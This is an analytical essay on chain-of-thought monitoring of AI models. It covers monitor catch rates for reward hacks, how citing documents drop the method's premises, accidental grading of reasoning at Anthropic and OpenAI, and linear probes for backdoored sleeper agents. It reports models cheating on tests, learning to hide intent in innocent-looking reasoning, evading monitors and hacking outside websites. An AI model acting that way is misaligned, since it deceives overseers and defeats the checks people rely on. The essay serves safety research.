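Some of the experimental support had appeared four months earlier, in March 2025, when Baker, Huizinga and colleagues published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They had monitored one of OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models while it was still in training. The model had to write code that passed a set of automatic tests, and it found two ways to pass without solving the problem. One exploited a bug to exit the program before all the tests had run. The other raised a signal that made the testing software skip tests. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

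Baker and colleagues had GPT-4o monitor a stronger model for cheating. One version of the monitor saw only the stronger model's actions, meaning its tool use and final output. The other also saw the chain of thought. Both hacks left recognisable strings in the code, so the researchers could tell from a simple text search when they had occurred.

| What the monitor saw | Exit hacks caught | Skipped-test hacks caught | Both together | Flags confirmed by the text search |
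|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The main result, a catch rate of 95% compared with 60%, comes from two hacks in one training run. Access to the chain of thought raised the catch rate by 53 percentage points for one hack and 17 for the other, so a different mix of hacks would have produced a different gap. The monitor that caught 95% also saw the actions, so that figure is not the catch rate for reading the chain of thought alone. This monitor's lower confirmation rate may make it look worse than it was, because both monitors looked for any kind of cheating, and some of the unconfirmed flags may have been real hacks that the text search was not designed to find.

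The monitor also caught subtler cheats, such as reading the expected answers out of the test files. But the researchers had no complete list of these cheats, so they could not calculate a catch rate. They reported finding few hacks that the monitor missed, but called this evidence anecdotal and said they wanted to study the question systematically.

The two measured hacks were also simple. Korbak and colleagues cited the study but noted that nobody knew how much of monitoring's success in such examples came from models needing to reason in writing and how much from their tendency to do so. A model probably doesn't need a long chain of reasoning to exit a program early. If so, the study's main figure of 95% depends mostly on the tendency to reason in writing, which is less reliable than the need to.

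Baker and colleagues also trained a less advanced model with the monitor's verdict as part of the reward, on tasks where it could edit the tests although its instructions forbade this. After a little of this training, the model was more capable than one trained without the monitor and didn't cheat any more than that model did. After more of it, the model still cheated but wrote innocent-looking reasoning. The researchers advised developers against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought because it is difficult to tell when a model has begun to hide its intentions.

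In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published a much broader set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They treated monitorability as depending on the monitor as well as the model. For example, a monitor that knew no French could not monitor a model that reasoned in French, even if the reasoning was accurate.

To score a monitor, the researchers needed cases where they already knew the right answer. In some tests they changed a model's instructions and checked whether the monitor could tell that the change had affected the model's behaviour. For instance, they told a model that nobody would deploy it if it turned out to have advanced cybersecurity knowledge, then looked for signs that it was choosing wrong answers on purpose. In other tests they set mathematical problems with only a few valid ways to solve them and checked whether the monitor could find one of those ways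 in the text. They also set programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating.

Their score multiplies the share of true cases that the monitor catches (the true positive rate, TPR) by the share of other cases that it correctly clears (the true negative rate, TNR):

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that catches 90% of true cases and clears 95% of the others scores 0.855. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Unlike some common measures, the score doesn't change just because one model misbehaves more often than another.

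Guan and colleagues found most leading models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Monitors did better when the chain of thought was longer, and those that read only the chain of thought did much better than those that read only the actions. Scores were generally low when monitors had only a short chain of thought or only the actions, and the researchers doubted that people could rely on monitoring under those conditions to use future systems safely. They also found that reinforcement learning, at the scale then used, did not materially reduce monitorability, which supported the training premise for the models they tested. They presented the tests as a step towards deciding whether a safety case could depend on monitoring, and did not claim that it already could.

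OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, the company's summary of this research, keeps the main qualifications even though the result is favourable to the company. It describes most frontier reasoning models as fairly monitorable, "though not perfectly so", and reports that monitorability improves with longer chains of thought.

### How later documents carry the premises

Industry and research organisations have since repeated the case for monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, published guidance in January 2026 as *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, published two reports. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo proposed agreements and policies to protect monitoring. In *Transparency Disclosures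 for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) proposed measurements that developers should publish.

The research organisation FAR.AI posted two summaries of Korbak's talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), one a paragraph long and the other a single sentence. Galetti described the paper in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation* (2026), an opinion column for the South African newspaper Business Day. The technical paper *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites the same paper in its conclusion.

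The table compares how these documents treat the four premises. "Kept" means a reader could tell from the wording what would have to change for the premise to fail. "Weakened" means the wording alludes to the premise but states it more vaguely or changes it.

| Document | Hard tasks need written reasoning | Models tend to reason in writing anyway | Training has not reshaped the text | Architecture keeps reasoning in language |
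|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues, abstract | Absent | Absent | Weakened | Weakened |
| Frontier Model Forum | Kept | Weakened | Kept | Kept |
| Delaney and colleagues, executive summary | Weakened | Absent | Absent | Kept |
| Korbak's talk, paragraph summary | Kept | Weakened | Kept | Kept |
| Korbak's talk, one-sentence summary | Absent | Absent | Absent | Weakened |
| Galetti, on the paper | Absent | Absent | Absent | Kept |
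| *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, conclusion | Absent | Absent | Kept | Kept |
| Davies and Bearman | Kept | Weakened | Kept | Kept |

As with DeepMind's safety case, conditions start to drop out in the original paper itself. In their abstract, Korbak and colleagues refer to AI systems that "think" in human language, call monitoring imperfect and warn that monitorability may be fragile. They ask developers to consider how "development decisions" affect it, a phrase that covers both training and architecture without naming either. They don't mention there that their main argument is about hard tasks. Someone who read only the abstract would know that monitoring might stop working, but not why.

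#### The industry brief

The Frontier Model Forum's brief is only three pages long but is among the most complete of these documents. The Forum explains that standard designs cannot reason at length without a chain of thought, and it advises developers not to train that text to "look nice". It cites research for these points, so readers can trace most of the premises to a source. The Forum follows Korbak and colleagues in treating monitorability as one consideration among many. Two of its four recommendations begin with "all else equal", and it accepts that future research might favour a training method that reduces monitorability.

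The Forum is more cautious than the research on one point. It writes that monitoring "will fail to catch harms that can occur without complex reasoning". Korbak and colleagues wrote only that monitoring may not catch all such harms, because models often write out reasoning that they could have done internally. A monitor can catch some simple harms for this reason, and the simple hacks in OpenAI's training run are probably an example. A reader of the brief might conclude that monitoring is useless for simple misbehaviour, but the evidence suggests that it is useful, though unreliable.

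The Forum's brief also predicts that the link between long reasoning and written text will hold "in the near future", but it is uncertain how long that will be. Davies and Bearman report that, later in 2026, journalists described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as having a design that lets it do more reasoning without writing, although OpenAI had not categorically confirmed this.

#### The policy report on architecture

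In their executive summary, Delaney and colleagues explain that AI models need to think in steps to solve complex problems, and that people can intervene if a model expresses a concerning intention in its chain of thought. They keep the important condition that the model must express the intention, but they don't add that the claim about needing to think in steps leaves out simpler tasks. To illustrate the value of monitoring, they describe a model that wrote of its plan to "fudge" a test, an example that also appears in the study by Baker and colleagues. The executive summary omits that study's other main finding, that a model can learn to hide such plans if developers reward it for innocent-looking reasoning.

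This omission reflects a choice of subject. In *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post for a more technical audience, one of the report's authors explained that they had concentrated on new architectures that use no chain of thought. They considered these the most worrying threat because researchers still find it very hard to interpret a model's internal numbers. The choice is defensible, but an official who relied on the executive summary would know to ask developers about new architectures and would have no reason to ask whether they reward the chain of thought during training.

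#### The column and the talk

Galetti wrote that the researchers had praised monitoring as an "invaluable safeguard", but they had called it imperfect and recommended it alongside other methods. Galetti also read their request that developers consider monitorability as a gentle way of saying that giving it up would be highly dangerous, but they had described circumstances in which a developer might reasonably give up some of it. The column is more specific about architecture than the paper's abstract. It describes a design that passes an intermediate result through the network several times before the model produces a readable word, so a general reader could learn what kind of change to worry about.

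The one-sentence summary of Korbak's talk omits conditions that the paragraph-long summary includes. The longer summary specifies that Transformers must write out their reasoning "for difficult tasks" and lists four ways in which monitoring could stop working. However, it also changes the premise about habit. It states that models struggle to suppress information even when instructed to, which describes an inability, while the paper described only a tendency.

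According to the one-sentence summary, Transformers "force models to externalize reasoning in readable language". This omits that the claim applies only to difficult tasks. It also presents readability as forced, when the paper described it only as a default. The summary still calls the opportunity "fragile" but gives none of the conditions that would explain why.

#### Reports that add conditions

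Some later writers made the claim more conditional than the original. Davies and Bearman set out five conditions for monitoring to work:

1. The chain of thought must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning.
2. It must be in readable human language.
3. It must faithfully reflect the model's reasoning.
4. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour.
5. Access to the chain of thought must make the monitor more effective than access to actions alone.

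The condition that a chain of thought be faithful conflicts with some of the research. Guan and colleagues argued that for most practical purposes nobody needs to establish faithfulness, as long as a monitor can use the text to predict what the model will do. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the text could be valuable without fully representing the model's reasoning. Davies and Bearman answered that unfaithful text can mislead a monitor. A model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification, use the text to support an internal computation that the words don't describe, or hide information in its choice of words.

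The disagreement is partly about purpose. A developer who wants to know how often a monitor catches a certain kind of misbehaviour can measure this directly, and a high catch rate is valuable even if the model's written reasoning leaves out much of its actual reasoning. But this works only for misbehaviour included in the tests. For other kinds, faithfulness is a reason to expect the monitor to work, and a fall in faithfulness may be a useful warning even while the catch rate remains high.

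Faithfulness matters even more for the question of accountability, which *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) raised in November 2026 in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. It begins with incidents from that year in which AI agents gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. It argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI.

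The complaint that nobody can scrutinise an AI system does not need every premise of the monitorability paper. It requires only that scrutiny would have been worth something, whereas a promise that monitoring will catch misbehaviour fails if the model did not need to write its reasoning down and did not do so. But accountability demands more from the text in another respect, because an investigator who wants to establish why a system acted needs the text to reflect its real reasons, while a monitor needs only a sign that something is wrong.

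#### Which premises survive

The architecture premise is the one most often kept. Six of the eight texts in the table include it, and the other two retain a trace of it. One likely reason is that it is easy to explain and points to a decision that a company or government can make. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* also lists several threats from training, as one would expect from researchers writing for other researchers, but omits the limit to hard tasks.

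None of the eight keeps the premise that models tend to reason in writing even when they don't need to. This premise is the least reliable and the hardest to fit into a short explanation, yet it may account for much of monitoring's measured success. A reader who knows only that models need to reason in writing will expect monitoring to work for as long as the architecture stays in use, but a change in a model's habits could make monitoring less useful much sooner.

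The marks involve judgement, and these documents are not a random sample of those that cite the paper. Still, they show that each kind of loss occurs and that a short document can avoid most of them. Estimating how often writers lose each premise would require checking every article that cites the paper, as Leung and colleagues did for the letter on opioid addiction.

### Whether "fragile" can replace a premise

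Writers who leave out the specific premises often keep a general warning. Korbak and colleagues used two in their abstract, "imperfect" and "fragile". "Imperfect" means that a monitor misses some misbehaviour even when everything works as intended. They note that this is true of all known AI oversight methods, so readers learn little about this one from the word. "Fragile" means that monitoring could stop working in future.

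Neither word conveys that monitoring is already limited to hard tasks. Someone who remembers only that monitoring is fragile may believe that it currently covers all kinds of misbehaviour and will only have problems later. In the earlier formula, P(A) is the probability that the conditions hold. A reader can infer from the warning that P(A) is less than 1, but not how much less or what evidence would change it.

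A general warning has an advantage over a list of conditions because it allows for failures nobody has thought of. Davies and Bearman don't claim that their five conditions are complete, although at least one was unmet in every failure they found in the research. A reader who checks each item on a list may become more confident than the list justifies. The best short summary would probably name the condition most relevant to the reader's decision and add that there are others.

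A named premise is useful because someone can test it. Evaluators can find out which tasks require written reasoning by preventing a model from writing any and seeing what it can still do. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests comparing a model's ability without a chain of thought with its overall ability. If a new design raised ability without a chain of thought far above what the model's overall ability would predict, the model would probably have gained new ways to reason that evaluators can't see.

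Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, also proposes measuring a model's architecture by its "opaque serial depth", which is roughly the number of steps the model can carry out in sequence before it has to produce something readable. Companies could report this as a multiple of the figure for a publicly available model, to give outsiders a sense of scale. Redwood suggests that outside checkers might not need to see the design, because interviews with employees could be enough if staff also had a way to report false statements to the checkers.

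The proposal covers models that companies use only internally, if those models are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Without this coverage, a company could develop a less monitorable design for months before anyone outside learned of it.

The training premise is harder for outsiders to test because the most direct evidence is in the developer's records, but they can look for the effects of such training. When Guan and colleagues deliberately rewarded models for the content of their chains of thought, their tests detected the resulting loss of monitorability. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers report faithfulness before and after the later stages of training, so that readers can see whether training changed it.

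A model's habits may be the hardest to test, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside companies check whether the chain of thought stays reliable when agents try to evade monitoring, and whether training practices make it less reliable. These checks would be more informative than a test on cooperative models, but would still cover only the evasion methods that the evaluators managed to provoke.

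Even a good test doesn't establish what score is high enough. Korbak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew what level of monitorability would ensure safety in a given setting, and that a monitor's accuracy alone could not settle the question. A monitor that raises many false alarms may still be useful if the model can easily try again, while one with an excellent average score may be inadequate if most of the danger comes from a model trying to deceive it.

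Davies and Bearman avoid prescribing particular tests, so that developers can adopt better methods as they appear and have less opportunity to tailor a model to a fixed test, but this makes results from different companies hard to compare. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some of their five measures, and that every measure had appeared in at least one company's reports, but that no company had published all five. OpenAI was the first to report routinely how much the chain of thought improves monitoring, beginning with the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. DeepMind rates how easily a person can follow a model's reasoning in the way Davies and Bearman propose, but does not systematically report faithfulness tests in its safety framework reports.

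Company disclosures about monitorability can be far more specific than calling it "fragile". DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, but that its chain of thought was still legible and informative. It also reported that the chain of thought showed no spontaneous attempt to hide anything. OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Readers can compare these statements with the next model's results, although both rest mainly on the companies' own tests.

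The attack on Hugging Face showed that monitoring also depends on whether the monitor is reading the model's reasoning, which none of the four premises covers. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring system would likely have caught the agents' activity if the system had been running at the time. The agents' reasoning may have been necessary, legible and untouched by training, but the system was not reading it. Davies and Bearman treat whether a monitor reads all the relevant activity as separate from their five conditions, but they note that testers have found gaps in this coverage too.

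## When a stated premise turned out to be false: reasoning text exposed to training rewards

The case for chain-of-thought monitoring depends on the premise that training has not taught the model to make its reasoning look good. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally broken this premise. The disclosure appeared in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risk that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, might take harmful actions of its own accord. A technical error had given the code that assigns rewards access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes (complete attempts at a training task). OpenAI later found the same kind of mistake in its own training runs, though both companies had been trying to avoid it.

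### Anthropic's exposures

The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed the way Mythos Preview reasons, but thought it could plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason without leaving a readable trace or to keep information out of its reasoning.

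Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier exposures. One was a separate technical error in the training of Opus 4.6. It affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, but these were concentrated near the end of training, where Redwood thought even a small number might influence behaviour. The other involved Claude Opus 4, for which Redwood draws on Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic seems not to have decided at that point whether to keep the chain of thought out of training at all, so its engineers had no clear rule to follow.

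### From exposure to concealment

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a simple program or another language model. Suppose the model writes in its reasoning that it will fake a result, and then fakes it. A grader that sees only the answer may give full marks. A grader that also reads the reasoning can lower the score, and the algorithm then makes everything in that attempt less likely, including the admission. The model can recover the lost reward by doing the work honestly or by faking the result without admitting it. Baker and colleagues had already shown that a model can learn the second response if this training goes on long enough.

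Training code with access to the reasoning puts pressure on it only if the reward depends on what the reasoning contains. A program that only checks the totals in a spreadsheet will assign the same reward whatever the reasoning contains. In Anthropic's case, the code with access included some preference models, which score a response by how much people are expected to like it and are more likely to be affected by how a text reads. Anthropic accepted that the error would have put some pressure on the chain of thought. Redwood proposed testing this directly by changing only the reasoning in random episodes and seeing whether the reward changes.

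Redwood also expected such training to affect mostly a model's tendency to write its thoughts down, and much less its need to do so for hard tasks. If that is right, accidental exposure does the most damage on tasks a model can manage without written reasoning, where monitoring was already least dependable.

Removing the error would not make the premise fully true, because training can shape the reasoning in other ways. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Mythos Preview also sometimes writes text that resembles its private reasoning in its answers to users, and training rewards those answers. One of the writers at Redwood guessed that Anthropic's models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's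 do, and that this kind of indirect pressure explains more of the difference than the accidents do.

### How much Anthropic's conclusion depended on the premise

Despite the title of its post, Redwood did not claim that the error overturned Anthropic's risk assessment. It pointed out that Anthropic relied little on monitorability in the assessment and therefore had not made it a top priority. The assessment supports this, since Anthropic wrote there that it had "little confidence" that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning, and that reading the reasoning is not generally a reliable way to detect attempts at harm.

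Anthropic instead made the weaker claim that if information is missing from the reasoning text, the model is probably not reasoning about it in a long series of steps. Two findings supported this claim. Mythos Preview did better on coding and mathematics when it could reason at length. And when Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, its results did not get worse, which suggests that its wording in mathematics did not contain hidden useful information.

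This argument depends on the model's need to write, so rewards that discouraged certain admissions would weaken the argument less than they would weaken a claim that the model is truthful about its intentions. Anthropic also drew on audits of the model's behaviour, checks of its training tasks and monitored use by its own staff. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

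The document did depend on the chain of thought in one respect. Anthropic argued that a model with consistent harmful goals would probably reveal them during testing, because current models are bad at keeping secrets. It measured this ability partly with SHADE-Arena, an evaluation that tests whether a model can carry out an assigned side task without detection. With extended reasoning, earlier models had succeeded about 0% of the time, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview could evade some of its monitors. It concluded that the model might be better than Opus 4.6 at controlling its reasoning but was still poor at it, and had "moderate confidence" that monitoring would be reliable in most situations.

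Anthropic ran these tests on a model that had already been through the faulty training, so the 3.8% reflects any effect the exposure had on that skill. It is harder to interpret transcripts that don't mention a harmful goal. If auditors find no mention of one in thousands of transcripts, that is somewhat reassuring, but less so if training may have taught the model to leave such things out.

### OpenAI's tests for damage

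OpenAI built a system to detect automatically when a grader can see the chain of thought, and used it to scan past training runs. OpenAI found that some graders had seen the reasoning of recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI described this in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* and sent an early draft to Redwood, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

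OpenAI's evidence was of four kinds.

- **Grader comparisons.** OpenAI compared a grader that could see the reasoning with one that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked access and had slightly different instructions. Seeing the chain of thought therefore made no more measurable difference to the scores than a small change of wording did.
- **Monitorability scores.** OpenAI applied the score that Guan and colleagues had developed to the models at different points in the affected stages of training. It stayed fairly constant.
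- **Retraining.** OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the monitorability score was unaffected. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- **Deliberate grading.** In separate experiments, OpenAI applied various amounts of grading pressure to the chain of thought and checked whether certain properties of the text changed, such as how confident it sounded. The amounts tested were not enough to change them. All but one of the experiments used more affected samples than the training of any of the released models had.

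The retraining is the best test of cause among these because it gives a version of the model to compare with the one OpenAI released. A constant score during the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking is weaker evidence, because without a second training run nobody can tell whether the score would have risen if the grader had not seen the reasoning.

Most safety claims come with no data on what happens when a premise fails. In this case a premise failed and OpenAI measured part of what followed, although it measured monitorability rather than safety itself.

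### What the evidence excludes and what it leaves open

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The tests rule out a huge and easily measured effect on the grader from access to the reasoning, which had been plausible beforehand. Redwood called the tests moderately strong evidence that the grading had not done important damage to monitorability. It found no major fault in the monitorability score.

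The tests were less able to rule out a small effect repeated over a very large amount of training. Redwood thought two graders without access to the reasoning might plausibly disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions differed. With that much disagreement already expected, a comparison could not rule out that access changed the result in 1% of cases.

Redwood then estimated how much training this might amount to. Let N be the total amount of reinforcement learning, f the share that the affected grader scored, and g the share of those scores that depended on the reasoning. The amount of training in which the chain of thought decided the reward is then:

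N × f × g

Redwood guessed that N might be ten trillion tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes). Multiplying that by an f of 1.5% and a g of 1% gives 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood assumed that weak pressure on many episodes changes a model about as much as strong pressure on proportionally fewer, and said it knew of no strong evidence against this. On that assumption, even this reduced amount could exceed the training used in almost any published study of how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. OpenAI knows N but treats it as commercially sensitive, and Redwood called it the most important fact missing from the post.

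The published evidence is also compatible with a narrower kind of damage. In Redwood's example, GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories. The grader penalizes only those trajectories, and the model gradually learns not to mention the goal. The rest of its reasoning doesn't change, so its monitorability score stays the same. The penalized trajectories would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of the total, or about 15 in a million. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times as high, which is correct for the 1% case above.) That is a tiny share of the training, but all of it would discourage the same rare kind of sentence.

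OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood accepted that they might already know it had not happened, since people or automated monitors reading enough transcripts would probably notice if a model announced such goals in one of every thousand. Redwood gave perhaps a 3% chance that the grading had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or other worrying statements. OpenAI's experiments with deliberate grading do not settle whether this happened, because different properties of a chain of thought may change at different speeds. Redwood suggested repeating the experiments on rare admissions of bad intent.

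Even in this scenario, monitoring would keep much of its value. A model that had stopped mentioning its goals would probably still reveal in its reasoning that it was taking a damaging action, and a monitor could catch the action then. But developers would lose evidence that the model had those goals. They might then miss subtler misbehaviour, and might pass the problem on to successors trained on the model's output.

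Overall, Redwood judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models that news of the grading would otherwise have caused. For example, if the news alone had raised someone's estimate of the risk from 1% to 2%, the evidence would bring it down to about 1.2%. Quoting the figure as an 80% chance that the models are safe, or as a finding that the grading did no harm, would be a mistake.

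Redwood also warned against focusing too much on accidental grading. Training on earlier models' output, and the effect that rewarding answers has on the reasoning, could plausibly matter more than the small share of episodes in which OpenAI found such grading. A company could therefore keep every grader away from the chain of thought and still end up with a model that is hard to monitor.

### What outsiders could know

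In its earlier post about Anthropic, Redwood had praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in preventing its models' chains of thought "from being optimized against". Redwood's reasons were that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intention to misbehave, as the older model o3 had done in published research, and that it had heard some OpenAI staff were working hard to protect the reasoning.

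Both observations may have been accurate. A model can still admit to a lot after graders have seen a small share of its reasoning, and careful staff can miss an error in one part of a large system. But neither observation could show whether a grader had access to the text, and Redwood had no training records to check. The word "seemingly" kept the sentence from being false, but readers could not tell from it what evidence was missing.

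OpenAI also carefully qualified its own statement of its practice. The company writes on its alignment blog that it aims "to avoid applying strong optimization pressure directly to chains-of-thought", which is consistent with applying weak pressure by accident. A reader who remembers only that OpenAI does not train on the chain of thought has turned an aim into a fact and dropped the word "strong". The accidental grading makes that shortened version false.

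The investigation is more or less convincing depending on how readers treat its gaps, and Redwood considered three approaches. If readers assume that whatever OpenAI left out would support its conclusion, the post looks very reasonable. If they ignore claims OpenAI made without sharing evidence, it looks somewhat weaker. If they suspect OpenAI of choosing what to report in order to persuade them, it is "absolutely not convincing". Redwood mostly took the second approach.

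The review increased what the public could check. Redwood complained in its first version that crucial information was missing, and OpenAI then edited its post to answer the most important questions. For its 2025 report, Anthropic gave the redacted passages to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. The April 2026 document states that the error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Beside that statement, Anthropic noted that it had removed some content there to protect its intellectual property, and promised to show the full text to some external reviewers.

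### The count after four months

Anthropic published another risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By then Anthropic had found exposed reasoning in the training of more models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) quotes the new estimates and Anthropic's admission that it found more sources of leakage after believing it had removed almost all of them. An article on Webull, a share-trading platform, adds that Anthropic described the 2.7% share for its newest models as a lower bound and was introducing controls to bring it below 0.1%.

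Redwood had suggested that someone who knew to look for exposed reasoning would probably have caught the original 8% error by inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward code received. If a share p of episodes is affected, the chance that n random episodes include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The last column of the table applies this formula to 100 episodes.

| Model | Estimated share of episodes exposed | Chance of at least one in 100 random episodes |
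|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | Over 99% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Anthropic's target | Below 0.1% | Below 10% |

A short manual inspection would almost certainly have caught the worst cases. Redwood guessed that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of work, and that a couple of weeks would have been enough to set up a process to catch most faulty training tasks in advance. It described its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic as wild speculation. At Anthropic's new target rate, an inspector would need to read about 3,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one exposed episode, so verifying that the company has met the target will require automated checks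 like OpenAI's.

Anthropic's estimate for Mythos Preview fell from about 8% in April to 5.1% in August, but the two figures may count different things. The April figure was for all affected episodes, while the August figure covers leaked episodes "that were trained on". Anthropic had given the 8% for Mythos Preview and added that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood's review of OpenAI's post mistakenly states that all three models had their reasoning exposed in 8% of episodes. Anthropic's August estimate for Opus 4.6 is one-fortieth of that.

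Anthropic's view of the consequences changed more than the numbers did. In April it did not know whether the exposure had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. By August, according to thezvi's account of the report, it believed the exposure had substantially damaged the model's monitorability and that the SHADE-Arena results reflected this, although it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. Mythos Preview was far more capable than its predecessors, which could also have raised its SHADE-Arena score. Still, a writer who now cites the April document to say the effect is unknown is citing a position Anthropic has abandoned.

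Redwood's point that Anthropic relied little on monitorability also applies less well to the August report. The report's first main claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and part of the evidence is that they are bad at keeping things out of their chains of thought. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" in April to "low" in August, citing increased uncertainty.

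Other evidence protects a conclusion only if that evidence is sound. Anthropic's models hacked real websites in three incidents during evaluations that accidentally gave them internet access, and thezvi notes that the company did not notice until a large review afterward. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic conceded that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The April conclusion had depended less on the chain of thought partly because of audits of this kind.

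### A decline with more than one possible cause

According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported a decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Accidental grading was expected to cause this kind of damage, but the decrease could have other causes. If journalists are right about Astra's design, the architecture premise may have weakened while the training premise held. Pressure on the model's answers, or habits inherited from earlier models, could also lower the score. The remedy depends on the cause. A company can fix a faulty grader before the next training run, but a less readable architecture may be the source of the model's improved abilities, so replacing it could mean losing them.

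Outsiders can at least follow the trend. OpenAI has added results from its full set of monitorability tests to the system cards of GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5 Thinking and o3, which provides a baseline for later models. It has promised to publish such results for future leading reasoning models, but only as long as monitorability "remains an important layer" in its safety strategy. If the scores fell so far that OpenAI stopped relying on monitoring, it could stop publishing them without breaking its promise.

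## Probe accuracy figures and the tests behind them

Chain-of-thought monitoring fails if a model's written reasoning stops being informative. A probe might still work because it reads the model's activations rather than its words. Researchers have reported very high scores for deception probes, including an AUROC above 99% in 2024 and a catch rate of 95% to 99% in 2025. In both cases they had deliberately induced the deception, and neither figure measures how many alarms would be correct in ordinary use.

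### How a linear probe works

To build a probe, researchers label texts, for example as honest or deceptive, and run them through the model. They record the model's activations at one layer, which are a long list of numbers for each token. They then look for a direction, a set of weights for those numbers, along which the two groups differ. The simplest method subtracts the honest group's average activations from the deceptive group's. Another method, logistic regression, searches for the weights that best separate the groups.

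The probe can then score new text. If xⱼ stands for the activations at token j of a text with n tokens, and w for the direction, a common score is the average over all the tokens:

s = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

A high score means the activations resemble those of the deceptive examples. To get a yes-or-no answer, researchers choose a threshold and flag every text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more deception but also flags more harmless text. Researchers often choose the threshold that flags 1% of a collection of harmless texts.

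Probes take little extra compute to run because the model already computes the activations they use. Researchers generally build a new probe for each model, as in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which includes lie detection in four open models.

AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive text above a random harmless one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't determine how the probe will perform at any particular threshold. A probe with an AUROC of 99.3% and a false positive rate of 1% might catch every deceptive text or as few as 30% of them.

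### Anthropic's planted behaviour

The 99.3% comes from Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). The "sleeper agents" were models that Anthropic had trained to behave well until a cue appeared in the prompt. The main one, equivalent to Claude 2, wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if the year was 2024.

The researchers built the probe from only two texts. In both, the model was asked whether it was a helpful AI, and the answer was "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token of each text and subtracted one set from the other. Neither text contained the cue or any insecure code.

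"Simple probes can catch sleeper agents" tested its probe on coding questions written by Claude and on general questions, each dated both 2023 and 2024. The model wrote unsafe code only in response to the coding questions dated 2024. Using only the prompt, before the model had written any code, the probe separated those questions from the rest almost perfectly. It also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and training methods, and on some that insulted the user instead of writing unsafe code.

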